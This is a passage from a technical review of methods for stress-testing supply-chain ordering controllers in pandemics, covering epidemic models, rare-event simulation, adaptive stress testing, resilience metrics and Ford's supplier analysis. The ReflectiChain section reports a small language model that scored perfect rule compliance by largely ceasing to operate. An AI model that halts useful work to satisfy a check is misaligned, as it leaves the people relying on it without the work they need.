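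If every infected worker stays at home and workers catch the disease as often as other people, peak staff absence is also 23%. If only 60% of infected workers stay at home, absence peaks at 14%. School closures and quarantine rules raise absence further because they keep healthy people away from work. Absence at a single site can also be much higher than the average. In a warehouse with 50 workers, the expected number of infections at the peak is about 12, but chance alone could make it 6 or 18, and the range is wider if colleagues infect each other.

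The plain model produces a single wave because it assumes that people behave the same way throughout and never lose their immunity. A second scenario adds restrictions that halve β, lowering *R*₀ from 2.5 to 1.25, until the outbreak dies down and the government lifts them. The first wave then peaks at about 2% and leaves 63% of people susceptible, enough for a second wave that peaks at about 5%. A controller that could not run a warehouse with a quarter of the staff missing might manage both waves easily, or it might cut its stocks in the lull and be unprepared for the second. The two scenarios use the same virus and differ only in the assumed government policy.

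### A simulated economy in an epidemic

Lazebnik (2024), in *Evaluating Supply Chain Resilience During Pandemic Using Agent-based Simulation*, connects an epidemic to a whole economy. The agent-based simulation follows individual people, who work and shop, and individual firms, which buy from one another and sell to those people. Each simulated economy has 1 to 20 locations, with 500 to 5,000 people and 5 to 50 firms in each location, and runs for a year in one-day steps. The firms and their trading links are synthetic because data on real firms' suppliers and finances are hard to obtain.

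The disease follows an SIR model with two more groups, the exposed, who carry the infection but do not yet pass it on, and the dead. It affects the economy in two ways. A person's demand for a product becomes

normal demand + sensitivity × (infected ÷ living population),

where each product can have its own sensitivity. Missing workers slow production, because a firm's preparation time grows by the factor

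all workers ÷ (all workers − infected − dead).

With 23% of the workforce infected and no deaths, a job that normally takes ten days takes thirteen. If a shop lacks a product, the customer goes without it, so the model counts unmet demand as lost sales, not as a backlog.

Before the epidemic, each firm chooses its suppliers. It can save money by buying only from the cheapest, or pay to set up links with more of them in case some fail. Lazebnik expresses the choice as two weights, one on profit and one on avoiding bankruptcy, and compares four sets of weights. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the firm's average funds with the time until it runs out of money.

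| What firms aim for | Score at the start | Score later in the epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Nearly the maximum | About 0.04 after two months |
| Preparation only | About 0.3 | About 0.2 after a year |
| Both equally | About 0.55 | About 0.2 after 40 days and 0.1 after 200 |
| A different mix for each firm | About 0.7 | About 0.35 after 240 days |

Lazebnik concludes that a balanced approach does better than either extreme, both in a pandemic and outside one. The scores only partly support this. Profit-seeking firms did best before the epidemic took hold, and firms that weighted profit and preparation equally ended up scoring lower than those that only prepared. Late in the year, the economy in which firms differed scored highest. A plausible reason is that some firms in a mixed economy survive when others fail, although the experiment does not isolate the cause.

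In the simulation, firms also needed much less preparation in an economy with two locations than in one with a single location, which Lazebnik attributes to the epidemic not striking everywhere at once. Further locations made less difference. A pandemic scenario that switches off every site on the same day may therefore overstate how much preparation firms need.

Lazebnik then trained a machine-learning model on 2.2 million simulated examples to predict the best weight on profit for a given firm. On further examples, its predictions were off by an average of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a small error, but it measures agreement with the simulation, not with real firms. The numbers of people and firms in a location together accounted for about 35% of the model's predictions, compared with 8% for the infection and recovery rates.

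The exact numbers may not be reliable. Prices never change and the pathogen never mutates, as Lazebnik acknowledges. The disease settings are also puzzling because Lazebnik takes them from COVID-19, but the equations multiply the infection rate by numbers of people instead of shares of the population. With the printed ranges, *R*₀ could be anything from 0.25 to 900. Either the program scales the rate in a way the paper does not describe, or some of the simulated diseases spread far faster than any known one. The link between infection and demand is also too simple. In the model, purchases peak when infections do, whereas British shoppers in March 2020 bought heavily in one week and cut back in the next, while the epidemic was still growing. A tester using this model for an ordering system would probably want to add a separate curve for panic buying.

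### Expert scenarios and national exercises

Experts can imagine events that are in no dataset. At the two American companies that Handfield and DeGrange interviewed, the process began with a map of suppliers and the products that depended on them. Teams from purchasing, sales, legal and government relations then wrote scenarios about tariffs, such as a doubling of the rate on China to 200%, and judged how likely each was. AI software estimated the effect on product costs and ranked the weak points.

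The same account shows where experts fall short. Both companies had expected new tariffs in 2025 but were unsure how large they would be, and they did no specific planning until the American government announced them on 2 April. Foreseeing a kind of event is easier than estimating its size, which the simulator requires as an input.

Governments write epidemic scenarios on a larger scale. The UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) quotes the national risk register's "reasonable worst case", a respiratory pandemic without countermeasures in which half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people go to hospital and 840,000 die. These figures are totals, but an ordering system needs a timeline. If half of a company's workers each miss one week, about 3% are away at any time when the absences are spread evenly over fifteen weeks, compared with 10% when they are spread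 over five.

Scenario builders can take the timeline and the confusion from national exercises. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) covers a three-day pandemic influenza exercise held in October 2016. Exercise Pegasus, in 2025, deliberately used a less familiar threat, a new enterovirus from a fictional island, so that officials would not just prepare for the last pandemic again. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or a form of paralysis. Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, lists the exercise days as 18 September (emergence), 9 October (containment) and 30 October (mitigation). Thousands of people from every region and nation of the UK took part. According to the statement on the UK Parliament site, the government planned to exercise a fourth phase, recovery, in 2026.

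The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that 17 local resilience forums, which coordinate emergency planning in their areas, took part in Solaris, a smaller tabletop exercise held in preparation for Pegasus. The forums complained of inconsistent guidance and problems with resources, and the organisers intended to use such feedback in designing Pegasus.

The UK government (2026) has published early findings from the Pegasus exercise in its pandemic strategy for England and promised the full report by winter 2026. The exercise showed that decision-making roles were not clear enough and that local organisations in particular needed better guidance. It also highlighted the need for departments to agree on who gets protective equipment first. The strategy now calls for a ranking based on workers' exposure, whether they can work safely without the equipment, how much other critical workers depend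 on them, and the wider effect on society.

This finding is easy to turn into a test. Halfway through a shortage, the authorities introduce a new priority list, and a hospital that had been receiving everything it ordered suddenly gets only 40 of every 100 boxes. A controller that assumes the shortfall is a temporary delay will keep ordering more. Few composed demand curves would include such an event, because it starts with a committee's decision rather than a change in demand or production.

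An exercise cannot provide repeated trials. Pegasus ran once, over three core days, with people discussing what they would do over a much longer period. An exercise can show that nobody knows who decides, but not how often an ordering program fails across a thousand versions of the same outbreak. Ivanov therefore considers it promising to combine expert exercises with computer simulation. Having people write the scenario and a program vary the numbers does seem the natural division of labour.

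### How likely a severe pandemic is

A company that has found a dangerous scenario still has to decide how much to spend preparing for it, and the scenario's likelihood seems important to that decision. Several groups have tried to estimate this likelihood from the history of epidemics.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by world population, and stopped at 1945 because vaccines and treatments changed the course of later epidemics. For severe epidemics, they found that the probability of exceeding an intensity *i* is roughly proportional to *i* to the power −0.71, so doubling the intensity lowers the probability by only about 39%. Statisticians call this a fat tail, meaning that extreme events are rare but much more common than a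 bell curve would imply.

To turn this into a frequency, Marani and colleagues combined it with the number of new epidemics each year from 2000 to 2019. An epidemic as intense as the influenza of 1918–20 would then come once in 400 years on average, and one with COVID-19's recorded death rate once in 59 years. They also considered how deadly COVID-19 might have been without restrictions, assuming eight times as many deaths. Such an event would come once in 209 years, and the chance of at least one in a lifetime of 100 years would be

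1 − (1 − 1/209)¹⁰⁰ = 38%.

The paper's summary misleadingly applies the 38% to "pandemics similar to COVID-19". At the death rate the world experienced during COVID-19, the same formula gives 82%.

Madhav and colleagues used a different method and found a somewhat higher frequency. They simulated the spread of respiratory viruses through the world's population in 100,000 versions of the coming year, and estimate the probability of a pandemic with COVID-19's death toll at 2–3% per year, or 18–26% over ten years. The two studies measure severity differently, one by the death rate and the other by total deaths, so their rough agreement is encouraging but doesn't confirm either estimate. Madhav and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound because it leaves out laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks and many kinds of disease.

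Estimates for the very worst events depend heavily on the choice of formula. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, examined epidemics over 2,500 years and found the distribution of deaths so fat-tailed that, in their view, the extreme risk should override conclusions from ordinary epidemic models. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a power law and a log-normal curve to the same 72 epidemics and found that the two were very close over most of the data. However, the power law has an infinite average number of deaths, while the log-normal curve has a finite average and gives the largest events a lower probability. The data cannot easily settle which curve is right. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) had only 18 events with a million deaths or more.

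### Planning by impact

David Simchi-Levi, co-author of the 2020 call for supply-chain stress tests, is the best-known advocate of planning without these probabilities. He argues that companies cannot estimate the chances of rare events well, and for many purposes don't need to. If a supplier's factory stops for eight weeks, the buyer lacks the same parts whether the cause was a fire, a flood or an epidemic. The planner therefore removes one site at a time from a model of the supply chain, calculates the loss that would remain even with the best use of the other sites, and ranks the sites by that loss.

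Whether a company should buy a reserve of medical supplies can depend on which published estimate of pandemic risk it uses. Suppose the reserve costs £1 million a year and would prevent a loss of £50 million in a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. If the yearly probability of such a pandemic is 3%, the reserve is worth £1.5 million a year and the company should buy it. At 2%, the reserve breaks even. At one in 59 (about 1.7%), it is worth about £850,000 a year and the company should not buy it. Serious researchers have published all three probabilities.

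But companies need some idea of how often failures happen to set a budget, because any site in the supply chain could fail badly and no company can insure itself against every such failure. Madhav and colleagues apply this reasoning to governments, arguing that measures that look barely worthwhile against a once-in-a-century event may be excellent value if the true risk is several times higher. They also worry that officials who regard pandemics as unpredictable will assume nobody can plan for them.

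Pandemics pose a further difficulty for the impact method because they close several sites at once. A network of 100 sites has 100 possible single failures, 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. A planner can't examine every larger combination, and choosing the plausible ones requires judging likelihood, which the method is meant to avoid. The method also requires an estimate of how long each site would be out of operation, which may be as uncertain as the probability of the disruption.

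The dispute over how often severe pandemics occur matters less for testing an ordering system. The historical frequencies are based on deaths, which are a poor guide to orders. Instacart's predictions failed in mid-March 2020, before most of the deaths had occurred, and the French electricity forecasts failed because of the lockdown. Many remedies, such as capping the size of an order or putting an end date on a manual override, are also cheap enough to adopt whether severe pandemics come every 33 years or every 59. The frequency becomes important when the remedy is expensive, such as stockpiling a warehouse full of masks.

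## Searching for the scenarios that cause failure

A written list of scenarios tests a controller only against events that somebody thought of. In many of the studies Ivanov reviews, researchers applied a single shock, such as the loss of a supplier, and recorded how performance changed. Only two of the 61 papers treat warehouse disruptions as a separate category. Adding scenarios to the list helps less than one might expect, because the order and timing of events also matter. If a supplier is either open or closed each week, a year has 2⁵² possible sequences, or about 4.5 quadrillion, even without changes in demand or staffing.

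In reverse stress testing, a term from banking, the tester starts by defining a failure, such as a hospital store running out of gloves, and then looks for events that would produce it. A computer can do most of this search by running a simulator repeatedly and concentrating on events that bring the store closer to running out. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating how probable failure is. Engineers developed many of these methods for aircraft and self-driving cars. Most of the methods need only the controller's inputs and outputs, so they could also test a formula, a neural network or a language model that orders stock.

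### Importance sampling

Suppose a store receives one delivery a week and holds enough stock to miss two deliveries in a row, but not three. Its supplier closes in any given week with a probability of 0.02. If closures are independent, the probability that the supplier closes in all of the next three weeks is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008,

or one in 125,000. A tester who simulates the three weeks at random will need 125,000 runs, on average, to see a single failure.

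Importance sampling makes closures common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so:

1. Raise the weekly probability of a closure from 0.02 to, say, 0.5.
2. Run the simulation 1,000 times. About 125 runs will contain three closures.
3. Give each failed run a weight, which is its real probability divided by its probability in the simulation. Here the weight is (0.02 ÷ 0.5)³ = 0.000064.
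4. Add up the weights of the failed runs and divide by the total number of runs. The result is 125 × 0.000064 ÷ 1,000 = 0.000008.

The estimate from 1,000 such runs is typically within about 8% of the true value. Ordinary simulation would need about 18 million runs to be as precise.

The method is correct on average as long as the altered simulation can still produce every kind of failure, but in practice it must also produce each kind often enough. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) show what happens when it doesn't in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. They tested a controller that balances a pendulum, which can fall to the left or the right with a total probability of about 2 in 100,000. An older form of importance sampling learned to push the pendulum in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000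 runs each, its estimates were on average about 54% too low and differed little from one another, so repeating the test would have made the wrong answer look more reliable.

Delecki and colleagues reduced the average error to 6% by letting the disturbance depend on the pendulum's current position and speed. Their program simulates a batch of runs, favours those that are both likely and close to failure, trains a neural network to produce more like them, and repeats. The same problem could arise in a store that can run out either because its supplier closes or because demand surges. A search that learns only to close the supplier will miss the risk from demand.

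### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A second learner controls the disturbances, and the tester rewards it for making the controller fail through events that are as ordinary as possible. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use this reward:

| Point in the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | *B*, a fixed bonus |
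| The run ends without a failure | −*d*, where *d* measures how far the run was from failure |
| Any earlier step | ln *p*(*x* given *s*), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance *x* in state *s* |

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the step rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. In the store example, three closures score 3 × ln 0.02 = −11.7. Suppose the store also runs out if a closure coincides with a surge in demand, which has a probability of 0.001. That failure scores ln 0.02 + ln 0.001 = −10.8, ignoring the small deductions for ordinary weeks. It is more likely than three closures, so a successful search will settle on it. The bonus must be large because the learner would otherwise score better by leaving the supplier open and the store well stocked.

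The distance *d* gives the learner something to improve before it has found any failure. For a store, it could be the smallest number of boxes left on the shelf during the run. The reward is the same for every failure, so running one box short counts as much as running out for a month. A tester worried about long shortages has to define failure as a long shortage.

The learner can also work without direct control over closures and demand. Lee and colleagues let it choose the simulator's random seed at each step instead. A tree search extends the sequences of seeds that have scored well so far and occasionally tries new ones. Testers can therefore use the method with a complicated simulator whose inner workings they cannot see.

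They applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. In 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the search found 18 in which the aircraft came dangerously close. Random simulation found none in the same computing time. In encounters between three aircraft, the search found cases in which all three received the same instruction to climb, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

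Some of the other failures were less informative. In several, one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another just as they were about to pass. Pilots rarely fly like that, and Lee and colleagues point out that such cases are even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator left out the early warnings pilots receive. An inventory simulator can produce similarly misleading failures if it leaves out emergency purchases or managers who telephone the supplier. Somebody who knows the business therefore has to examine each failure and decide whether the controller or the simulator is at fault.

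Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other. They also warn that the search can get stuck on a less likely failure and that it requires accurate models of everyone involved. The limit applies to each failure separately, not to their combined probability. Three closures have a probability of 0.000008 in any particular three weeks, but about 0.0004 over a year, because the sequence can begin in any of 50 weeks.

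A variant of the method compares two controllers by searching for disturbances that make one fail but not the other. Starting from 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 10 that could lead to a near-collision under ACAS X but not under the system it was to replace, and 22 that could do so only under the older system. A retailer that regularly retrains its ordering network, as Alibaba does, could use this variant to look for shortages that the new version would cause but the old one would avoid.

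### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery turns a collection of individual failures into a simple rule, so that a planner knows what to watch for. An example is "the store runs out when lead times exceed nine days and demand is more than 1.8 times normal". The tester first simulates many possible futures and marks the ones that end in failure. An algorithm then searches for ranges of conditions that contain most of the failures and few of the futures that don't end in failure.

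The usual algorithm is the patient rule induction method (PRIM). As *REDS* (2019) describes it, PRIM begins with a box that contains every simulated future. It tries removing a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the futures, from each end of each condition's range in turn. It makes whichever cut leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box, then repeats the process on the smaller box. A second set of simulations, not used to choose the cuts, helps determine when to stop.

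Analysts judge a box by its coverage, the share of all failures that it contains, and its density, the share of futures in the box that are failures. If 100 of 1,000 futures end in failure and a box contains 120 futures, 80 of which are failures, its coverage is 80% and its density is 67%. Further cuts to the box tend to raise density but lower coverage. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), decision trees often do better than PRIM on both measures, but researchers have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

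Water managers have used the method on the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in the American Southwest. In a study completed in 2012, the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules. This made 23,508 futures, and a computer model simulated each one month by month to 2060. One failure they examined was the level of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, falling below 1,000 feet. In the simulations, the states that depend on the lake were vulnerable when the long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was an eight-year drought with an average below 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Such conditions appear in the historical record.

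The planners then tested strategies that respond to warning signs. Whenever reservoir levels or the river's flow over the previous five years dropped below a chosen threshold, the model added another measure, such as water reuse or desalination. A hospital could test emergency orders the same way, with thresholds for lead time and demand.

In *Looking Beyond Risk*, Prairie (2021) explains why it helps to ask which conditions would cause Lake Powell, the reservoir upstream, to fall below 3,490 feet. Managers can observe those conditions, whereas an estimate of the probability of the fall depends heavily on assumptions and can change quickly. Prairie analysed 332 sequences of river flow together, without selecting a best one. For its work on the river's rules after 2026, the Bureau planned to use 400 sequences of 30 years each, again to identify dangerous conditions rather than predict the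 future (Maven's Notebook, *A new lens on the Colorado River*, 2025).

The river has since become a more urgent case. The Bureau of Reclamation (2026) reports that the two reservoirs together hold about 12.5 million acre-feet, less than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. A 1922 agreement allots the seven states 15 million acre-feet a year. The bureau's draft assessment of new rules includes charts of the conditions that could push Lake Powell below 3,500 feet.

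### When closures come in clusters

The calculation for the store assumed that a closure in one week has no bearing on the next. In an epidemic, it probably does. If each closure makes another one 80% likely in the following week, the probability of three in a row is

0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0128,

or about one in 78. This is 1,600 times the earlier figure.

This can happen even if the supplier is closed in the same share of weeks, such as 2%, in both versions. Independent closures then happen about once a year and nearly always last a single week, while clustered closures happen about once in five years and last five weeks on average. A store with five years of records has roughly a one-in-three chance of having seen no clustered closure, so its own data may not be enough to tell which version is true.

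Importance sampling does not prevent this mistake, because the same 1,000 runs, with the same 125 failures, give a precise-looking estimate under either assumption. Only the weights differ. Each failed run has a weight of 0.000064 if closures are independent and (0.02 ÷ 0.5) × (0.8 ÷ 0.5) × (0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.1024 if they are clustered. The tester can compare the assumptions without running the simulator again, which is a good reason to report the result under several of them.

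The assumption also affects which failure adaptive stress testing finds. Three clustered closures are now the most likely failure, scoring −4.4, well above the −10.8 for a closure combined with a surge in demand. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time, but they allow the probabilities of disturbances to depend on the simulator's state. A tester can therefore include last week's closure in the state and make another closure more likely.

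Scenario discovery doesn't estimate how likely scenarios are, but it can produce the same unrealistic combinations as a hand-built grid if the tester varies every condition independently. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* examines this problem for hundreds of water users in the Colorado basin and argues that assuming independence can change which conditions seem most important and which policies seem most robust.

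### ReflectiChain and Semi-Sim

Language models can also produce scenarios, since they can write an export ban as a government might announce it. *From Topology to Trajectory* (Luo, 2026) uses a "macro-environment" language model to generate sudden policy shocks, such as export bans and sanctions, in Semi-Sim, a simulation of a semiconductor supply chain. The scenarios also include shortages of materials. The first version of Semi-Sim has six companies, seven links between them and 30 time steps.

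Luo built Semi-Sim to test ReflectiChain, a planner that combines a language model with a small learned simulator. The language model proposes several plans, a language-model critic scores how well each plan complies with the rules, and the simulator predicts its physical result. ReflectiChain carries out the plan with the best combined score. It later reviews its decisions against their outcomes and adjusts the language model.

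The operability ratio measures how far a supply chain keeps working. In the April tests, ReflectiChain scored 88.5%, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model working alone, scored 13.3%. Qwen2.5-7B had a perfect compliance score of 100, against 95.4 for ReflectiChain, because it largely stopped operating and so broke no rules. A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning could not interpret the written rules and scored 0% for operability.

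*ReflectiChain* (Luo, June 2026) describes a larger Semi-Sim with ten companies and about 30 links. Most of the disruptions are random. Six types of disturbance occur with a probability of 0.15 per step, and each run includes two to four written restrictions, such as a ban on dealing with one company. A separate adversary cuts the most central link, meaning the one used by the largest number of shortest routes through the network. ReflectiChain kept an operability ratio of 82.3% under such attacks. The two results are not comparable because the benchmark changed.

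Neither version searches for failures as adaptive stress testing does. Luo describes no reward for the April model when its shocks cause the planner to fail. The June adversary follows a fixed rule that targets the most central link, which may not be the most damaging one to lose if it has a good substitute. Semi-Sim can therefore show how a planner handles harsh events, but not which failure is most likely or how often failures would occur.

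In the June paper, Luo also acknowledges "circular evaluation", meaning that the critic and the adversary use the same family of language models. Related models tend to share assumptions. If both assume that a backup supplier has spare capacity, the adversary will not produce a scenario in which the backup runs out, and the critic will not object to a plan that relies on it. The planner then passes a test that related models have set and partly scored. It is unclear how far this problem applies to the attacks, because cutting the most central link takes a simple calculation and Luo does not explain what the language model contributes.

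As a partial safeguard, ReflectiChain uses fixed rules that give a score of zero to any plan that ships more than the available stock, exceeds a link's capacity or uses a closed link. When Luo removed these checks, compliance fell by 15.8 percentage points, to 68.5%, so the critic alone was evidently missing many violations. In one example from the April paper, the critic gave all three proposed plans a score of 85, although the simulator predicted that one would do harm. But the rules only check plans, so they cannot supply a scenario that the models did not generate, and Luo accepts that the rest of the scoring still depends on a language model. A more independent test would take its shocks from historical records, human experts or a numerical search.

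### The cost of searching with language models

A simulator can run a formula millions of times at almost no cost, but a language model needs computing time for every decision. If each decision costs one cent and the store makes three decisions per run, the 1,000 runs of importance sampling cost $30, while the 18 million ordinary runs cost $540,000. ReflectiChain would cost considerably more because it proposes and scores several plans for each decision. Luo found that going from one proposal to three improved performance by 28% in the April tests, but going from five to ten added little and raised costs unsustainably.

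Importance sampling saves fewer runs when the failure comes from the language model. The tester can make closures more frequent but often can't do the same for the model's rare, wild orders. If the model mishandles only one in 50 runs with three closures, the 125 such runs will contain two or three mistakes, too few for a reliable estimate. Repeating a run from its seed is also harder, because the simulator's seed does not fix the randomness in the model's output.

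*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) suggests a way to test with fewer runs of the system. The tester runs the system on a few carefully chosen cases, fits a faster statistical model to the results, and applies importance sampling to that model. This should work well if the system behaves similarly in similar conditions. A language model may not, since a small change in the wording of an announcement can change what it orders.

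A tester could instead search for failures with a controller that needs little computation, such as an order-up-to policy, and replay only the worst scenarios with the language model. That would expose weaknesses that both controllers share, such as too little stock to cover three missed deliveries, but it would miss failures specific to the language model, such as cancelling an order because it misread a supplier's notice.

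## Measuring failure and recovery

After a search has found the runs that fail, a tester still has to decide how bad each one is and which of two controllers did better overall. The obvious yardstick is average cost. Suppose that two controllers each go through the same epidemic 100 times, with different random events in each run. The first costs $10,000 every time. The second costs $8,000 in 93 runs, $20,000 in six and $100,000 in one. The second controller's average is

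(93 × 8,000 + 6 × 20,000 + 100,000) ÷ 100 = $9,640,

so it looks slightly better, although it is the only one that ever causes a disaster. *Beyond Expected Profit* (2026), a paper on ordering from limited demand data, points out that a firm can end up with unsold stock and large write-offs even when its ordering decisions yield attractive profits on average.

Profit can also hide poor service. Barati and Hu (2026) tested a trained ordering policy on four unfamiliar networks in *gym-invmgmt*, a set of simulated supply chains for comparing ordering methods. The policy made a profit on all four but could not reliably supply the new shops.

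### The worst few per cent of runs

Worst-run cost distinguishes the two controllers, at $10,000 for the first and $100,000 for the second. But it also depends on the size of the test, so the same controller will tend to look worse when it is tested over more runs. If a disaster happens in 1% of runs, a test of ten runs has about a 10% chance of including at least one, while a test of 100 runs has a 63% chance.

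Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is steadier. The tester chooses a share, such as 5%, and averages the costs of the worst 5% of runs. For the first controller, that is still $10,000. For the second, it is

(100,000 + 4 × 20,000) ÷ 5 = $36,000.

Value at risk, an older measure, is the cost at which the worst 5% begins, which is $20,000 here. If the worst run had cost $200,000 instead of $100,000, value at risk would not have changed, but CVaR would have risen to $56,000. *MORSE* (2025), a study of learned supply-chain policies, uses CVaR because CVaR responds to rare extreme outcomes that hardly affect value at risk.

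Estimating CVaR takes many runs. Barati and Hu run each scenario with ten random seeds, and the worst 5% of ten runs is half a run. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory to estimate the tail of the loss distribution from less extreme losses. This requires fewer runs, but the estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the tail, as do estimates of the deadliest pandemics.

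A CVaR figure also means little unless the tester states what varied between the runs. If every run uses the same epidemic scenario, CVaR measures how badly the controller might do once that epidemic has begun, without accounting for how likely the epidemic is. If the runs come from importance sampling, the tester has to apply the weights before picking out the worst 5%. *Beyond Expected Profit* adds a source of variation that is easy to forget, which is the sample of past demand used to train a learning method. A different sample would have produced a different order. A company that applies the same method to hundreds of similar products faces this risk hundreds of times. Language models can also produce different results in otherwise identical runs.

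### The service curve

Cost figures depend on the price that somebody has put on a missed delivery. Many testers therefore plot service over time, usually as the fill rate. The curve runs level, drops after the shock and climbs back. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of disruptions on a metro, sorts the usual measures of such curves into magnitude, duration, area and rate. For a store, the magnitude is the depth of the drop in service, the duration is the time from the first drop to recovery, and the rate is the speed of the fall or the climb. The area is

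area lost = sum over all weeks of (normal fill rate − actual fill rate).

When demand is steady, the area equals the number of weeks' demand that went unserved. The hospital glove store hands out 70 boxes a week and normally fills every request. If its fill rate drops to 20% for one week, it falls 56 boxes short, or 0.8 weeks of demand. A drop to 90% for eight weeks produces the same shortfall. The wards could probably manage with 10% fewer gloves for eight weeks, but not with 80% fewer for one week.

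Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) warn that a deep, short dip and a shallow, long one can have the same area. *RESMETRIC*, their software tool for analysing such curves, also counts the time a system spends below a minimum level. With a minimum of 80%, the store spends a week below it in the first case and no time in the second.

The area in the formula is misleading when demand rises during the shock, so in an epidemic it is safer to count the missing boxes. A week with an 80% fill rate leaves the wards 14 boxes short at normal demand, but 28 boxes short if demand has doubled.

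The recorded date of a failure depends on where it is measured. As Ivanov explains, a warehouse's fill rate falls as soon as stock is missing, while on-time delivery to customers falls later because some goods are already on their way.

All these measures require analysts to identify when the disruption starts and ends. In *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026) object that analysts usually choose these times by hand or take them from the known dates of the event, so different analysts can get different results from the same curve. They trained programs to recognise the stages in simulated failures of wireless networks, then applied them to a simulated airport in bad weather. The best programs' estimates of overall resilience were off by less than 1% for the networks and by about 2% to 10% for the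 airport.

Measurements that stop when the shock ends miss part of the recovery. The airport's runways regain their capacity when the weather clears, but the airport needs more time to work through the queue of aircraft. A store with a backlog also needs time to catch up after its supplier reopens.

Automatic boundaries are consistent but not necessarily right. Koenig and colleagues compared four programs that identify gases in a pipeline. One method of finding dips found several in the record of a program that kept learning, while another found only one. The researchers also scored how much each program's resilience improved from dip to dip. The program that never updated its training had the lowest overall accuracy but the highest improvement score under both methods, so a high improvement score does not necessarily indicate a good system.

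A well-measured curve still describes only one event. *Do we practice what we preach* (2024), a paper on how researchers measure resilience, discusses studies that use several curves to assess how a system responds to different disruptions. Averaging the curves can hide severe failures, though. If 95 of 100 runs keep a fill rate of 100% and five fall to zero, the average curve never goes below 95%. It is better to calculate the area lost in each run and average the worst five, which applies CVaR to service instead of money.

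### Time to survive and time to recover at Ford

Before a disruption, a company can estimate how long a stopped site would need to return to full operation (time to recover) and how long the company could keep meeting demand without that site (time to survive). David Simchi-Levi's method of planning by impact relies on both. Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, describe how they applied it at Ford over three years.

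Ford used 35 billion parts a year in more than 50 plants. It had 1,400 direct suppliers with about 4,400 sites, and up to nine further tiers of suppliers behind them. In 2011, floods in Thailand stopped a second-tier supplier, and Ford had to halt worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines. Its managers estimated that a conventional risk analysis of all direct suppliers would take two or three years, by which time it would be out of date.

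The model closes one site for its time to recover and looks for the response that loses the least. In its simplest form, it minimises

profit per vehicle × vehicles lost, added up over all models of vehicle,

under two conditions:

- For each model of vehicle, production + vehicles lost ≥ demand × time to recover − stock.
- For each plant still working, production ≤ weekly capacity × time to recover.

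A fuller version follows parts through several tiers. To calculate the time to survive, the program keeps the same kind of conditions, sets the losses to zero and finds the longest closure that still satisfies them. The researchers added this calculation partly because suppliers tend to be optimistic about how fast they would recover. A mistake in a supplier's estimate hardly matters if the time to survive is 20 weeks and the supplier promises to recover in three, but Ford needs to question the supplier closely if the time to survive is only a few days. Many suppliers had a time to survive of less than a week.

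Of the 4,534 sites in one analysis, 2,773 (61%) could have closed without any loss of vehicle sales, and 408 (9%) fell into the category with the highest losses. Elsewhere the paper reports 2,600 supplier sites whose closure would reduce production, but this analysis implies 1,761. The counts may come from different dates, since the result changes with stock levels.

The potential loss did not correlate with how much Ford spent at a site. One hidden risk was a cheap sensor that many vehicles needed but the purchasing department had given little attention. Ford decided to give more attention to 1,500 additional sites and found that over 400 sites in its monitoring programme posed little risk. A two-week closure at one of the newly identified high-impact sites would cost between several hundred thousand dollars and $2.5 billion in revenue.

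These results show where Ford was exposed, but Simchi-Levi and colleagues do not compare the cost of a real disruption with and without the model. Five of the nine researchers worked for Ford, and they disguised the company's data before publication, so outsiders cannot check the figures. In SupplyChainBrain's *A Stress Test for Supply Chains, Part 2* (2021), Simchi-Levi reports similar discoveries at other companies, including small suppliers whose failure could stop a whole production line. Some of these companies changed their safety stocks or standardised components as a result.

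The calculation assumes a nearly perfect response. The program is given the length of the closure on the first day, ignores normal processing times and, in the fuller version, reroutes materials at no significant cost. The calculation therefore measures the weakness of the supply chain, not of the controller, which makes it a useful baseline. If the best possible response to a closure loses $100,000 and a controller loses $160,000 in the same simulation, $60,000 of the loss comes from the controller's decisions.

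Part of that $60,000 may be unavoidable because nobody knows in advance how long a closure will last. The Ford team found that the best plan for a closure of one length can be a poor plan for another. In their procedure, managers rank the possible durations by importance, and the program finds a plan that cannot be improved for one duration without making it worse for another.

### Sizing a reserve

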